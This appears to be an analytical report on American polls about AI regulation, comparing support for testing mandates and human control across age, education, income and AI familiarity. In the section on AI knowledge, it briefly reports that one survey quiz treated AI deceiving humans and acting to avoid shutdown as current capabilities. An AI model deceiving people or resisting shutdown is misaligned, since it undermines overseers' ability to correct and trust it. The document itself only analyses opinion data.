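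Majorities of every age group in the poll wanted powerful AI kept under human control, but the margins differed greatly. Among voters under 35, 74% supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, compared with 94% of those aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute, however, states in its report on the poll that the margins in favor of human control hold across age groups.

### What could explain the conflict

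The Maryland survey had no "not sure" option, so some young people with no firm view may have said yes. That can't account for the whole difference, because even if every unsure voter under 35 had supported the testing bill, support in that group would have been 68%. Unsure answers also explain little of the age gap within AIPI's poll. Across the eight questions, the oldest group led the youngest by 23.5 points on average, and by 21.5 points among people who gave an opinion.

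Chance doesn't explain the gaps well either. The poll included 215 voters under 35 and 306 aged 65 and over. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error for a gap between these groups is about 12 points, and seven of the eight gaps are larger.

The young people in the sample may still have been unusual. AIPI interviewed only 55 Hispanic voters and weighted them up to 11% of the sample, so each counted about twice on average. Hispanic voters made up 23% of the weighted under-35 group, and that share came from at most 55 people, probably about half that many. If all the young Hispanic voters had opposed the testing bill, support among other voters under 35 would be about 60%, still far below the 83% in the oldest group. But opposition among those other young voters would be only 12%. The reported 32% opposition is therefore less reliable than the finding that young voters were less supportive.

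Some people click through online polls without reading them, and young panelists might do so more often. If voters under 35 who answered carelessly chose each of the three available answers equally often, they could make up at most 24% of their age group, because only 8% of the group picked "no regulation" over guardrails. They would then account for no more than 8 points of the 32% opposition to the testing bill.

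Differences in schooling explain even less, about 2 points of the 37-point age gap. About 26% of voters under 35 had a bachelor's degree, compared with 40% of those aged 65 and over, and graduates were 14 points more likely than other voters to support the bill.

The two polls also asked about different policies. The Maryland proposal covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and many young adults are applying for all three. The testing bill covered the most powerful AI systems, and the argument for it mentioned foreign adversaries, a subject that seems to matter less to young voters. In the same poll, 54% of voters under 35 cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies than about giving developers freedom to innovate, compared with 87% of those aged 65 and over. But the age gap on having government experts test for national security risks was only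 13 points, so the security theme can't be the whole explanation.

When AIPI offered a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and no regulation, 64% of young voters chose the ban, almost the same as the 63% of all voters. But young voters were more willing than older ones to let companies lead on safety. Among voters under 35, 35% favored company-led safety standards and 28% favored voluntary review, compared with 15% for each among those aged 65 and over.

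Voters under 35 were also less likely than the oldest voters to express support on each of the poll's eight support-or-oppose questions, which included ones on export controls and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Support ranged from 41% to 53% among voters under 35 and from 61% to 83% among the oldest voters. Younger voters' low support for the testing bill may therefore have little to do with testing.

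Young people's support may simply be weaker, which would probably make it vary more with the question. In June 2026, Verasight found that 47% of adults under 30 strongly supported making companies publish their safety test results, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over. Since 89% of all adults supported the idea at least mildly, much of that gap may be in how strongly people support it. Across the eight AIPI questions in the table, support did vary more among voters under 35, by 31 points compared with 20 among the oldest voters.

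Other surveys offer some evidence that older people are more in favor of regulation, though none asked about a testing mandate. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. With education, income and several attitudes held constant, people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those aged 18 to 34. That estimate combines all seven countries, so the difference in the United States may be larger or smaller.

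Age made less difference in two American surveys from 2025. Vigers and Lall report that majorities in all key groups of adults in Gallup's spring survey wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn survey, adults aged 18 to 54 and those aged 55 and over ranked their three favorite approaches in the same order, with heavily regulated development first, though the level of support may still have differed between the two groups.

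Older Americans probably support testing of advanced models more firmly than young adults do. The size of the gap is uncertain because the large differences come from one poll, which included 215 voters under 35. A pollster could resolve much of the conflict between the findings by asking one large sample of young adults about both loan software and advanced models, in random order and with the same answer options.

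### Education and income

The results for education are more consistent. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, support rose with each level of schooling, from 75% among people with a high school education or less to 93% among those with a postgraduate degree. If the first group had 400 people and the second had 150, the margin of error for this 18-point gap would be about 6 points.

College graduates were also more supportive than other voters on all eight of AIPI's questions, by 8.5 points on average. The gap was widest on the testing bill, which 80% of graduates and 66% of other voters supported, and narrowest on required review (67% and 63%). Assuming a quarter of the graduates in the Maryland survey had a postgraduate degree, as in AIPI's sample, the gap there was similar, with support at about 85% among graduates and 77% among everyone else.

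Unsure answers account for more than half of the education gap in AIPI's eight questions, but very little of the age gap. On the testing bill, 19% of voters without a degree were not sure, compared with 11% of graduates. Among people who gave an opinion, the average education gap across the eight questions falls from 8.5 points to about 4, and on required review it reverses slightly, with 74% support among graduates and 76% among others. In the Maryland survey, some of the 25% opposition among the least educated may likewise have come from people with no firm view.

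Support in the Maryland survey also rose with income, from about 72% among people earning less than $50,000 to about 87% among those earning more than $100,000. People with more schooling usually earn more, so the differences by income and by education may overlap. The published results do not show whether graduates on low incomes were more supportive than non-graduates with the same income.

Lundgren and Tallberg did separate the two, though only for regulation in general. Their regression estimates how the answer changes with one trait while the others stay the same.

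| Comparison | Difference in agreement that AI requires regulation (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| High rather than low education | +0.66 |
| High rather than low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 and over rather than 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| Sees AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Passed a short quiz on AI | +0.26 |

Education and income each mattered independently, about as much as seeing AI as a risk. All the traits in the model, including country, together explain only about 15% of the variation in the answers.

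People with more education and income may support regulation for reasons other than fear of AI. In an experiment within the same survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. A safety goal made a proposal about 12.5 points more likely to be chosen on average. This effect was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. People with all three also had a stronger preference for government over technology firms. They may be more comfortable with government rules, even if they are less willing to give up innovation for safety.

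Careless answers may exaggerate the effects of age and education in this study. The survey included an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, which 43.5% of American respondents failed to follow. People who click at random average about 4 on a seven-point scale, below the American average of 5.4. If young or less educated people answered carelessly more often, they would appear less favorable to regulation than they are. Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the experiment's analysis with only attentive respondents and found much the same preferences, but that check covered the choices between proposals, not the differences in the table.

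### Having heard of AI, using it and knowing about it

Familiarity with AI can mean having heard of it, using it, or knowing what it can do. A person can use a chatbot every day without knowing much about AI, or follow the news closely without ever having tried one.

Americans no longer differ much in whether they have heard of AI. Uchida, summarizing Gallup's 2025 survey, reports that 98% of adults had seen or heard something about AI in the previous year. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% or 90% of every age group had heard of ChatGPT. Asking how much people have heard is more useful. When the Program for Public Consultation did so, 30% answered "a lot" and 9% "nothing at all". It published those answers by party, and comparing parties can't show whether hearing more about AI makes people more supportive of testing.

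People are more evenly split on whether they use AI. Verasight's *How AI use is spreading while trust trails* (2026) reports that about 62% of 1,519 adults surveyed from September 3 to 8, 2025 had used AI tools in the past month. About a month earlier, another Verasight survey found broad support for a pause on more powerful AI. In that survey, 79% favored requiring developers to pass independent safety tests before releasing powerful new models, 8% were opposed and 14% were not sure.

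Those two results set a minimum for support among AI users. If 62% of adults use AI and 79% favor the tests, at least 41% of adults do both, which is about two-thirds of users. Actual support among users is probably higher, since it would be that low only if every adult who did not favor the tests used AI. The calculation assumes that the two samples represent the same public, and it can't show whether users are more or less supportive than non-users.

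AI users trust AI more than adults overall do, but adults who trust it are nearly as likely as others to want safety rules. In Gallup's spring 2025 survey, 46% of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Vigers and Lall also report that 30% of those who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI, as did 56% of those who preferred the fastest possible development. Since 80% of adults wanted to keep the rules, 24% of adults both trusted AI and wanted to keep them. That is 77% of those who trusted AI, and the same calculation gives 81% for everyone else.

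Trust therefore made little difference to support for safety rules in that survey. If using AI affected people's views only through trust, support would be less than a point lower among users than among all adults. Use could also affect views in other ways, such as through direct experience of a chatbot's mistakes. The effect of use is also hard to separate from that of age, which NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) calls one of the clearest dividing lines in AI use, although the gap between age groups is narrowing.

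Knowledge of AI is harder to measure, because people rate themselves differently depending on how the question is worded. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 47% of adults thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. Around the same time, 60% told Gallup that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were more cautious about developing superhuman AI, but those who rated their own knowledge highly were less cautious. The test asked which of 16 things AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought that companies should never develop superhuman AI or should do so only once it was shown to be safe and controllable, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. (The matching figures for expert-level AI add up to 109% among high scorers, so at least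 one of them must be wrong.) People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were unusually likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%, compared with 39% of low scorers and 39% of daily AI users.

Age may account for part of this contrast. Nearly half of the high scorers (47%) were 55 or older, while younger people, especially young men, were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge. Regulation was popular in all of these groups. High scorers and self-described experts both gave the most support to regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, while daily users gave the most support to regulating it like software.

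The quiz may have measured worry as well as knowledge. It counted people as correct if they said that AI can already deceive humans or act to avoid being shut down. People alarmed about AI are more likely to believe both, with or without technical knowledge, and more likely to want strict rules. A quiz about neutral facts would avoid this problem.

Lundgren and Tallberg gave people a short quiz that asked them to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared result of AI. The 23% who got all three right scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation than everyone else, less than half the difference between people with high and low education. Some of that gap may reflect attention rather than knowledge, because a person clicking at random would rarely pass. People who passed also had a stronger preference for government over technology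 firms to write the rules, but their preference for safety over innovation was about the same as everyone else's. Knowing more about AI may therefore affect whom people want to write the rules more than how much they value safety.
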